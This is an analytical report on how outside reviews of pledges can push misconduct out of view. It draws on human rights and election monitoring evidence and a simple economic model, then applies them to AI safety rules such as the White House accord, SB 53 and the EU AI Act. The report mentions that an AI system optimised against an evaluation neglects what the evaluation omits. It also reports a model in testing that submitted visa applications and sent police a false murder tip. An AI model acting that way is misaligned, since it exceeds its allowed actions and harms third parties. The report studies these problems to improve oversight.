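# Designing reviews of AI pledges so that misconduct does not move out of view

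## How outside review can move misconduct instead of ending it

A pledge is a public commitment that a company or a state makes about its own conduct, usually with no legal penalty for breaking it. For example, an AI developer may promise to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, or a government may promise to stop torturing prisoners. Such promises are easy to make, so outsiders often want to check them. A review regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures for checking them. The rules determine who may inspect what, how often and with how much warning.

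Most experience with outside review comes from human rights and arms control, and much of it from three international bodies. The UN Human Rights Council, which replaced the UN Commission on Human Rights in 2006, examines the human rights record of every UN member state in turn. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and former weapons sites under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The states that the IAEA and the OPCW inspect have mostly signed binding treaties, which are firmer commitments than pledges. The Human Rights Council relies mainly on publicity, so its position is closer to that of anyone trying to check a voluntary promise.

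The Council's main procedure is the Universal Periodic Review, which Schmidt (2025) describes in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*. The government under review submits a report on itself, and UN bodies, non-governmental organisations and national human rights institutions contribute their own documents. A delegation, often with a minister in it, then faces three and a half hours of questions and criticism from other governments, which made about 150 recommendations per review in the first two cycles. The government accepts or declines each recommendation, and accepting one is in effect making a pledge. The record of its answers becomes the basis for its next review.

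Every outside review covers only part of what the reviewed party does. Inspectors have limited time and a limited mandate, and the reviewed party usually knows roughly what those limits are. If the misconduct served a purpose, such as winning an election or keeping an opposition frightened, the party may still have that purpose after the reviewers arrive. One way to pursue it is to do the harm where nobody checks. This is displacement, the movement of misconduct from activities, places or times that outsiders review to ones that they do not.

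### What moves, and where it goes

Misconduct can shift from one kind of act to another. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) describes the case of General Sani Abacha, who seized power in Nigeria in 1993. Amnesty International, the Western press and the UN soon condemned him. His government held local elections and made a few other marginal improvements to political rights, while its security forces terrorised citizens to keep them away from the polls. Anyone scoring Nigeria only on whether it held elections would have recorded progress.

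Misconduct can also move between places. A ruling party that expects observers at some polling stations can cheat in regions without them. Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino (2018), in *Tying Incumbents’ Hands*, count this among the ordinary responses to election monitoring.

In Armenia, election manipulation moved to the months before election day, when it was harder to attribute to anyone. Fraudulent voting and counting were so widespread in the 2003 elections that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which sends election observers, issued a damning report. The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* recounts that before the next elections, President Robert Kocharian and his allies cultivated biased media coverage and pressed government employees into campaigning for them. Pro-government forces won the 2007 parliamentary vote, and the observers gave Armenia a passing grade.

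Finally, a different actor can take over the same misconduct. Leaders often leave violence to militias with only loose ties to the state so that they can deny having ordered it. Schmidt describes a similar arrangement inside governments, where decision-makers delegate abuse in ways that preserve deniability, and the agents who carry it out then work to shield themselves from oversight. If militias have taken over the violence from the army, a review that covers only the army will miss much of it.

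Terms for these shifts vary. Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, reserve "displacement" for the same misconduct at another time or place, and call a shift to a different type of misconduct "counteraction". This section uses "displacement" for both, since the distinction matters for the statistics discussed later but matters less to the person detained.

### Evidence from naming and shaming

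Much of the quantitative evidence comes from research on "naming and shaming", the practice of publicising a government's abuses in the hope that embarrassment or outside pressure will end them. Hafner-Burton ran the first global statistical test of the practice, using data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. The test draws on three sources of criticism: Amnesty International's press releases and background reports (more than 13,000 documents), articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and condemning resolutions of the former UN Commission on Human Rights. Each country is scored from 0 to 3 for each year, according to how many of these sources criticised it.

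Hafner-Burton measured abuse on two scales. One runs from 0 to 8 and covers killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, which Hafner-Burton calls political terror. The other runs from 0 to 6 and covers violations of political rights, such as rigged electoral rules. Hafner-Burton then examined how criticism in one year related to abuse in the next, holding constant a country's earlier abuse, wealth, population, wars, treaty commitments and whether it was a democracy.

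Terror did not fall after shaming on any of these measures, and more criticism from Amnesty was associated with slightly more terror. When Hafner-Burton split terror into its parts, torture rose by 0.047 points and disappearances by 0.029 points for each additional source of criticism, on scales from 0 to 2. These increases are small. If a country went from no criticism to criticism from all three sources, its torture score would rise by about 0.14 points, or a fourteenth of the scale. But violations of political rights tended to fall. In the basic model, that decline was too small to distinguish from chance. It was clearer three years after the shaming. At five years it was at the edge of statistical significance, while terror was 0.2 points higher. After ten years, neither change was distinguishable from zero.

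This evidence is less solid than its reputation might suggest. In a reduced sample of forty countries, Hafner-Burton also compared each country with its own record over time, which removes fixed differences between countries. In that comparison, the improvement in political rights disappeared in every region, and the rise in terror remained clear only in the Americas.

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for why the two trends might diverge, and only the first is displacement. Some rulers act strategically, offering an election as a concession and using terror to make sure they do not lose it. Others want to reform but can change the law more easily than they can control police officers, prison guards or armed groups. Nigeria had both kinds of ruler in quick succession. Abacha fits the strategic account. Olusegun Obasanjo, the elected president who took office after military rule ended,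 fits the second. He opened investigations into past abuses and dismissed senior officers, but within months ethnic and local fighting had killed almost 1,000 people. Nobody in the presidency had displaced that violence. Hafner-Burton says the statistics cannot separate the two accounts.

The index also doesn't record what the criticism was about, so a government criticized for torture and one criticized for censorship get the same score. UN condemnations can identify the abuse, which allows a closer match between criticism and conduct. When the Human Rights Council or its predecessor condemned a government for one form of physical violence, that form tended to decline and other forms tended to increase. Some governments that gave up one tactic took up as many as three new ones. This is the most direct statistical sign that misconduct shifts from one kind of act to another.

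This is still a correlation. Something else could have driven both the condemnation and the change of tactics, even though the condemnation was measured first. The pressures on different abuses are also often hard to separate, because only 17 per cent of the country-years in which the UN condemned any physical abuse involved one form alone.

### Who gets shamed, and who does the counting

Amnesty writes more about powerful countries. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible terror score, but only three of them (China, Russia and Sierra Leone) were among the ten countries Amnesty criticised most, a list that also included the United Kingdom and the United States. The UN is more likely to condemn a government as its record gets worse, which is a bigger problem for measuring the effect of condemnation. Such a government's record may well keep getting worse even without condemnation,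 so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the decline to the condemnation.

Scholars have long accepted that a treaty deserves no credit for the good behaviour of states that would have behaved well anyway. Strezhnev and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, criticism should not be blamed for abuses that states would have committed without it.

Hafner-Burton tried to address the problem with instrumental variables. An instrument affects who gets shamed but has no separate effect on abuse, so it mimics a random draw. For terror, the instruments were the size of a country's armed forces and the share of UN General Assembly votes it missed. Neither is convincing. A large army might affect repression directly in several ways, and by the usual test the two instruments together predicted shaming too weakly to be reliable, which Hafner-Burton acknowledges. The estimate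 for terror is positive but far from statistically significant. The instruments for political rights were stronger, and there the finding that violations declined held up, but only barely.

The measures of abuse are really measures of reported abuse. Hafner-Burton's terror scale, for instance, comes from the US State Department's annual country reports. If shaming draws more journalists and investigators to a country, recorded torture can rise while actual torture stays flat. Recorded abuse can also fall when actual abuse does not. International campaigns depend on local organisations for their facts, and *Silencing Their Critics* (Smidt, Perera and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that some governments restrict those organisations to stop the flow of information. A government that succeeds will have less abuse on record.

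This kind of error is especially awkward for the study of displacement, because reports are most likely to miss misconduct that has moved out of view. The data may therefore exaggerate displacement into acts that newly arrived investigators notice and understate displacement into acts that leave no witnesses. It is hard to say which error is larger.

*Human rights "naming & shaming" and civil war violence* (2012) concludes that yearly national totals cannot separate the mechanisms through which shaming might work. Finer data should help. *Patterns of Civilian Victimization in Response to International Human Rights Condemnation*, an April 2026 conference paper on Myanmar, uses data that vary by region as well as over time, and includes a measure of how intensively non-governmental organisations were monitoring. That measure would help distinguish a rise in violence from a rise in reporting.

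### Studies in which shaming helps

Other researchers find that conduct improves. In openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming*, the political scientists Amanda Murdie and David Davis report on a dataset of more than 400 activities that human rights organisations aimed at governments. Public criticism changed state practices only under certain conditions, the most important being an active community of rights organisations inside the country. *The path of the boomerang* separates the effects of the campaigns from those of the sanctions and military interventions that sometimes follow. It finds that the campaigns had a positive effect overall, but that interventions by outside powers made conditions worse and offset some of the gain. If that is right, other governments' interventions caused some of the harm that critics attribute to shaming.

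These designs also cannot easily detect when fear of publicity keeps a government from starting abuse. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* argues that this deterrence is the main benefit of campaigns, and concedes that they rarely stop abuse already under way. A dataset of shamed governments includes only those that the threat of publicity failed to deter. Hafner-Burton similarly notes that shamed governments may use more terror than before but still less than they would have used if nobody had been watching.

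These studies are evidence against the claim that outside criticism generally makes things worse, but they don't refute displacement. Human rights can improve on average across many countries while some of them shift to other abuses, and a study that tracks one overall human rights score would not detect the shift.

### Elections: cleaner counts, weaker institutions

Election observation is in some ways a better place to look for displacement, because the review happens at a known time. Most observers come for the vote and the count, so anyone who wants to cheat out of sight can do it during the year before.

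Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno studied 944 elections worldwide between 1990 and 2007 in *Can International Election Monitoring Harm Governance?* (2012). According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, high-quality monitoring was associated with later declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom. Simpser and Donno attribute this to governments turning to pre-election manipulation, which observers are less likely to criticise and foreign powers are less likely to punish. The displaced misconduct may well be worse than the original here, because manipulating the courts, the civil service and broadcasters does damage that outlasts the election, while stuffing a ballot box spoils only one election.

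Foreign governments reinforce the pattern by what they choose to condemn. In Ukraine in 2004, independent media faced a crackdown before the presidential election, and someone poisoned the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko. The United States and the European Union withheld condemnation until evidence of falsified votes appeared.

Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino reach a more positive conclusion from 580 elections in 108 countries between 1976 and 2009. In dictatorships, incumbents had smaller winning margins when observers were present, and the opposition was more likely to win. In democracies, the presence of observers made no difference. Governments have to invite observers, so selection is a problem here too. They tried to correct for it with instrumental variables and by comparing monitored elections with similar unmonitored ones.

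They expect some incumbents to shift fraud to other regions, earlier dates or subtler methods. But these are second choices that cost more or work less well, so the opposition still gains. On this view, displacement reduces the benefit of a review, but the review can still be worth having.

Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. Simpser and Donno look at institutions after the election, while Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino look at how close the election was. An incumbent could pressure the press, do it lasting harm, and still win by a smaller margin than ballot fraud would have produced. Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino also cite research in which manipulation before the vote is a potent tool, so it isn't safe to assume that substitutes for ballot fraud are always weaker. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much one values a free press relative to a fair count, which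 statistical analysis can't determine.

### When two trends are not displacement

Strezhnev and colleagues argue that when an abuse under review falls and another rises, the conclusion that the government swapped one for the other needs much more support than it usually gets.

Outside pressure might do harm in several ways. In counteraction, the government gives way on the abuse that outsiders are targeting and makes up for it with abuses elsewhere. Backlash is an open, angry reaction against the pressure, and it can occur whether or not the targeted abuse improves. In a trade-off, the government improves the targeted right but unintentionally harms something else, for instance because money ran short. All of these can look the same in the data.

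A little arithmetic makes the difficulty plain. Let *a* be the fall in the reviewed abuse after outside pressure, and *c* the rise in the unreviewed one. Let *d* be the part of that rise which the pressure would have caused anyway, by angering the government or frightening it. The rate of substitution, meaning the extra unreviewed abuse for each unit of reviewed abuse given up, is then

*k* = (*c* − *d*) / *a*

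If reviewed abuse falls by 10 incidents, unreviewed abuse rises by 4, and *d* is zero, then *k* is 0.4, meaning the government has replaced two-fifths of the reviewed abuse it gave up with unreviewed abuse. If the pressure alone would have produced those 4 incidents, *k* is zero and there was no swap, even though the observed figures are the same. Most studies in effect assume that *d* is zero, but Strezhnev and colleagues try a range of plausible values and check whether any substitution remains. They reworked two prominent findings this way, using data obtained from Hafner-Burton and the political scientist Yonatan Lupu, and judged the evidence for counteraction weak in both.

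Four more incidents do the same harm whether the government is substituting one abuse for another or retaliating against the review, but the remedy depends on which it is doing. Extending the review to the second abuse removes the reason to switch if the government is substituting, but gives it more to retaliate against if it is retaliating.

### A test by lottery

The cleanest way to deal with selection is to decide by chance who faces review. The Human Rights Council came close to this by accident on 21 September 2007, when it drew lots to set the order in which states would undergo the Universal Periodic Review. The order was not fully random, because Switzerland and Colombia volunteered and a separate rule fixed the year for 56 states that were on the Council or about to join it. But states under review in a given year look much like the others on a wide range of characteristics, so Schmidt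 compares the two groups from 2008 to 2020.

Review made governments more likely to grant amnesties to political opponents and to begin prosecuting their own officials for past abuses. It made them less likely to set up truth commissions, official inquiries into past violations. Schmidt found no effect on abuse itself, including torture and political killings.

In the first two cycles of reviews, governments used words beginning with "prosecut" 1,373 times in their comments and mentioned a truth commission six times. States held more trials, which their reviewers kept raising, and fewer truth commissions, which reviewers hardly asked for and which might have turned up new evidence against the state. Schmidt calls this reactivity, the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour when they know someone is measuring it. The effect was strongest where courts were weak and the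 executive could act quickly on its own.

Schmidt argues that abuse has not changed because the people who attend the review in Geneva often do not control the abuse. Police and prison services that torture have usually insulated themselves from their superiors. Some violations come from bad training or a backlog in the courts, which embarrassment will not fix within a year.

This evidence is stronger than that of the older studies, but it supports a narrower claim. Governments shifted their handling of the past towards gestures that reviewers could see and away from inquiries that might have helped reviewers see more. The evidence does not support the idea that review increases violence, or show that abuse moved from one form to another. The result on truth commissions also rests on few events, because there were only 34 worldwide in the whole period. And the lottery decided only when a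 state would be reviewed, not whether it would be, so it cannot show how governments would behave without reviews.

Improvement in the reviewed conduct is therefore weak evidence that a review has succeeded, since Armenia's reviewed conduct improved too. This applies to reviews of governments and of AI developers whose released models get more outside scrutiny than the ones they use in-house. The people a pledge is meant to protect care about total misconduct, including the part no reviewer has counted. What would reduce that total, and not only the reviewed part?

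## A simple model of when displacement happens

How much a review reduces total misconduct depends on how easily the reviewed party can shift its misconduct elsewhere. In a simple model of this, one actor, such as a government or a company, can break its pledge in two areas. These might be two regions in an election, two kinds of abuse, or an AI developer's released models and its in-house models. The actor commits *v*₁ violations in area 1 and *v*₂ in area 2, so the total is *V* = *v*₁ + *v*₂.

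Violations are worth something to the actor, but each additional one is worth less than the last, so the benefit is 12*V* − *V*²/2. In each area the actor also bears two costs. One is the expected penalty, 10*pv*, where *p* is the chance that reviewers detect a given violation and 10 is the penalty if they do. The other is the effort of committing violations, *v*²/2, which grows faster than *v* because the actor uses up the easiest opportunities first. The payoff is therefore

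12*V* − *V*²/2 − (10*p*₁*v*₁ + *v*₁²/2) − (10*p*₂*v*₂ + *v*₂²/2)

The actor keeps adding violations in an area until the next one costs as much as it brings in. For each area this gives

*v* = 12 − *V* − 10*p*

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Displacement comes from the *V* in this equation. When review pushes down violations in area 1, the total falls, further violations become more valuable to the actor, and it commits more of them in area 2.

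The numbers are invented, and only the pattern they produce matters. The table gives the results for six levels of review, rounded to two decimals.

| Review | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *v*₁ | *v*₂ | Total *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light in both areas | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 7.33 |
| Stronger in area 1 only | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 5.33 | 5.67 |
| The same increase, split between the areas | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.67 |
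| A check on an input that both areas need | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Certain detection in area 1 only | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| The same increase, split between the areas | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 4.33 |

### One area or both

Raising the chance of detection in area 1 from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts violations there by 91 per cent, but total violations fall by only 23 per cent. Looking only at area 1 would therefore overstate the review's effect. In the notation of the previous section, reviewed violations fall by *a* = 3.33 and unreviewed ones rise by *c* = 1.67. Nothing in the model makes the actor angry or frightened, so *d* is zero and the rate of substitution *k* is one half.

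Some violations need a shared input, such as money, specialist staff or AI chips. A check on that input can raise the chance of detection in both areas. If it raises both to 0.6, the total falls by 45 per cent, to 4. This is twice as much extra detection as in the one-area case, so the comparison is fair only if a single check delivers both increases.

The number of violations detected is a poor guide to how many occur or where. Under light review, reviewers expect to detect 0.73 violations. After review increases in area 1, they still expect to detect 0.73, because more violations take place where they seldom look. With the input check, they expect to detect 2.4, more than three times as many, although the actor commits only about half as many violations as at the start.

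### When concentrating effort wastes it

As long as the actor commits some violations in both areas, the total is

*V* = (24 − 10(*p*₁ + *p*₂)) / 3

The total depends only on the sum of the two detection chances, so spreading review across both areas does not always help. A reviewer who can add 0.5 to that sum gets a total of 5.67 whether they put it all into area 1 or add 0.25 to each area.

Splitting the added inspectors between the areas starts to help once no misconduct is left in area 1, which happens when *p*₁ reaches 0.65. Beyond that point, adding inspectors to area 1 deters nothing more, and total misconduct stays at 5.5 even if detection there becomes certain. If the added inspectors needed to make detection certain are instead split between the areas, the total falls to 4.33. A very clean record in the reviewed area may therefore be a reason to move some inspectors elsewhere.

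A reviewer can get the benefit of spreading without watching both areas. Suppose inspectors can make detection certain in only one area, and they choose it by a coin toss after the actor has made its plans. The actor then faces an average chance of 0.55 in each area, and the total is 4.33 instead of 5.5. If inspectors can raise the chance to only 0.6, the coin toss doesn't help, because an average of 0.35 in each area gives the same total as an announced 0.6 in one.

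### The theory behind it

Economists have studied this problem mostly in the workplace. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Its leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Pay for measured results makes people work harder, but it also shifts their attention toward what is measured.

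In the formula they derive for the best reward on the measured task, the numerator is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the same value for the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. The ratio *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂ is the effort that the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains. It is the workplace version of *k*, and in the two-area model it also equals one half.

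The subtraction matters when violations in the two areas do unequal harm. With *k* at one half, the narrow review prevents two violations in area 1 for every one it adds in area 2. The review therefore makes things worse if a violation in area 2 does more than twice the harm of one in area 1. Manipulating courts and broadcasters might well do more than twice the harm of stuffing ballot boxes. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise find cases where the best reward for a desirable, measurable task is zero. For instance, a homeowner who cannot measure a builder's care may do better to offer no bonus for finishing on time.

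In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same theory to AI systems themselves and prove that a system optimised against an evaluation under-invests in the qualities the evaluation omits.

Besides weakening the incentive, an employer can remove the competing activity. Many offices ban personal phone calls outright because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 per cent of working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such restrictions should be tightest where the main job is hardest to measure. In the two-area model, closing area 2 and still detecting 60 per cent of violations in area 1 gives a total of 3, which is better than detecting 60 per cent in both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Outside reviewers can seldom use that remedy, since they don't assign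 jobs inside a government or company.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) compares the choice of whether to announce what a test will cover with the choice of whether police should announce where they watch for speeding. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and speeding on any one mile is worth 4 to a driver. If the fine is 50 and the police keep their positions secret, the expected fine is 5 per mile and nobody speeds. If the fine is 30, the expected fine is 3 per mile and everybody speeds everywhere. The police would then do better to announce their positions, because drivers would at least slow down on those 10 miles.

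Lazear concludes that students who find learning difficult need to know exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard works better for more able students. This is a problem for surprise checks of pledges, because pledges usually carry weak penalties. If penalties are weak enough, secrecy about what will be checked can fail to deter any misconduct.

### What the model leaves out

The rate of substitution depends on the assumption that the effort required rises steadily. If violations took no effort, the actor would put them all wherever detection was least likely. The total would be 11 under light review and would stay at 11 when detection in area 1 rose to 0.6, but the input check would reduce it to 6. If instead violations never lost value as the total grew, the areas would be independent and violations would not move between them.

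Displacement was close to complete after a customs reform in the Philippines. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* reports that the government stepped up enforcement against one method of avoiding import duties, but only for shipments from some countries, which left the other shipments as a comparison group. Many importers switched to another method, and the data could not rule out that total avoidance had stayed the same. Importers switched more for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, which suggests that changing methods has a fixed cost that only large savings justify. The two-area model leaves out this cost. If switching has a fixed cost, a small increase in review might displace nothing while a larger one displaces a great deal, so a pilot scheme could be falsely reassuring.

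Violations can also be complements, meaning that each makes the other more worthwhile. An agency that has already falsified its records to hide one abuse may find a second one easier to hide. If we add 1.5 × *v*₁*v*₂ to the payoff, stronger review of area 1 reduces violations there from 7.33 to 4.67 and in area 2 from 7.33 to 6.67. Narrow review then prevents more violations than its own statistics show. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding teachers for test scores becomes more attractive if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

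Weak penalties make every kind of review less effective. If the penalty is 2 instead of 10, the total starts at 7.87, and raising detection to 0.6 in both areas lowers it only to 7.2.

The model also holds *p* fixed, but people learn how inspectors work. If the actor finds ways to halve its chance of detection under the input check, from 0.6 to 0.3, the total rises from 4 back to 6. More checking can even speed up this learning, as Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak found among vendors evading a ban on fish sales (*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, 2018).

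Finally, the model assumes that a single actor decides everything, so it does not fit the police forces Schmidt describes, whose violations the government answers for but does not control.

### Four questions for any remedy

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask whether the remedy covers every route to breaking rules on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. A party could lie about what it did with its chips, or report truthfully and hope nobody notices that it broke a rule. It could also run unreported work in a data centre that reviewers know about, or keep a whole data centre hidden. A violator needs only one of these routes and will tend to choose the safest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it on that route. Baker and colleagues allow for exceptions, for instance where the safest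 route is very expensive. That exception matters because, in the two-area model, effort costs determine whether a gap in coverage lets half of the prevented misconduct back in or all of it.

Displacement depends partly on whether the actor can predict the place, date or method of a check. An observer mission that always arrives for election day creates two areas, election day with a high *p* and the months before it with a low *p*. Unpredictable checks make *p* more even across the two, but Lazear's argument implies that this works only when the expected penalty is large enough to deter misconduct.

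An actor has the most reason to refuse the remedies that cover the most. In the two-area model, the actor's payoff is 40.3 under light review, 30.3 when reviewers concentrate on area 1, and 12 under the input check. The input check prevents twice as many violations as the narrow review but lowers the actor's payoff by nearly three times as much, so an actor free to choose its own reviewers will offer the narrow review.

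Refusal is a problem even between parties that both want restraint. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that might agree to pause frontier AI development and pay for monitoring. Each country refuses if monitoring would cost it more than it would gain from cooperating. In an illustrative example, doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Once a party has joined, the rules can attach consequences to refusal. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define non-cooperation as a violation in itself, and that reviewers can presume it hides something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

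If a finding carries no penalty, the total in the two-area model is 8 however good the detection is. The body that detects a violation often cannot punish it. The IAEA, for example, refers apparent violations to states, mainly by reporting them to the UN Security Council.

Detection can be far from certain and still deter cheating if the consequences are serious. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If the rival has a 32 per cent chance of discovering the advance in time and restarting its own programme, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement. A country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The calculation requires the rival to restart when it learns of the advance. If restarting would leave the rival worse off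 than waiting, its threat to restart is not credible, and monitoring does not deter cheating.

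## What reviews of AI pledges cover and leave out

A review of an AI developer usually needs a trigger, such as a model release, an accident or a scheduled date. Work that triggers no review falls in area 2 of the two-area model, where the chance of detection is low. At the end of 2026, the rules that matter most for the largest developers are a voluntary accord with the White House, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Members of Congress have proposed other rules.

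### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

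Each company made four commitments. It will monitor what its frontier models (the most capable ones) can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make a separate assessment. An independent committee of the board will oversee this work and receive everyone's reports.

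Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reproduces much of the accord's wording. The monitoring applies "during training and deployment", so the accord covers work done before a release. But the auditor only assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A company whose controls are narrow but work well could get a clean report.

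The accord itself set no dates. The companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The companies may therefore hire the auditors a month before the standards are in place. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

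The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In the two-area model, detection without a penalty does not deter misconduct. Still, a bad audit could drive away a company's customers or help someone sue the company. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise might count as deception. Trump did not name the commission when he listed the agencies that would catch bad actors, although its chair helps lead the task force.

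Ten days after the signing, the administration added a requirement to report incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and Philadelphia police said they had received a false murder tip from an Anthropic model. The task force responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. It called this "not optional" but did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to report, as Curi, Caputo and Fried noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). The rule also depends on companies noticing the incidents. Anthropic discovered these in late September, although the earliest visa application dated from May.

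The task force may yet ask for more. At its first official meeting in October, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The accord already names two of the report's three subjects, cybersecurity and biosecurity. The third is model control and accountability.

### California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

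SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and carries penalties. It applies to developers of models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The strictest requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

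Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework. The law makes some pledges legally binding but lets companies write most of the terms, which can make it hard to tell what counts as a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards did not apply to that model.

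SB 53 requires companies to disclose information to outsiders in three cases. When a company releases a model, it must publish a report on the model's risks and how it assessed them. When it learns of a critical safety incident, it must inform the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A large developer must also send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The public cannot see these summaries. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

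New York and Illinois have joined California in enacting rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The rules apply mainly when a provider places a model on the EU market. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

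### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the checking and what triggers it.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities or how much the developer puts into building them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

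Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the administration already does. Independent verification organisations, not government staff, would do the testing. The FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

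None of these is close to becoming law. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is so far the only Republican behind any of the three. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced MONITOR. Representative Lori Trahan has revised FRONTIER, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the new version. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Trump also opposes federal legislation. Even if SAFE passed, most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

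CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, a story about FRONTIER, reports that OpenAI has endorsed a measure requiring independent audits. The endorsement is consistent with the two-area model's prediction that companies will favour the narrower reviews. But a company that sincerely wanted outside checks would also support audits, so we can infer little about OpenAI's motive.

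### Where conduct could move

The table compares how the three existing regimes cover the places where misconduct could go. The entries describe what the rules cover on paper, which may be more than anyone checks.

| Where conduct could move | White House accord | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Probably covered, since the text does not limit "deployment" to public release | Company's framework and summaries of its own risk assessments | Disputed |
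| Research and testing before release | Training covered, other research unclear | Framework applies, but the public report comes only with release | Largely exempt, with disputed limits |
| Contractors and affiliates | Not mentioned in the four commitments | Affiliates' revenue counts towards the size test; sharing a model for development or evaluation is not a release | Depends on who counts as the provider |
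| Other jurisdictions | Six US companies | Companies that California's courts can reach | Providers anywhere, if the model is on the EU market |
| Models below a size threshold | No threshold stated | Exempt below 10²⁶ FLOP | Lighter duties below 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the Commission designates the model |
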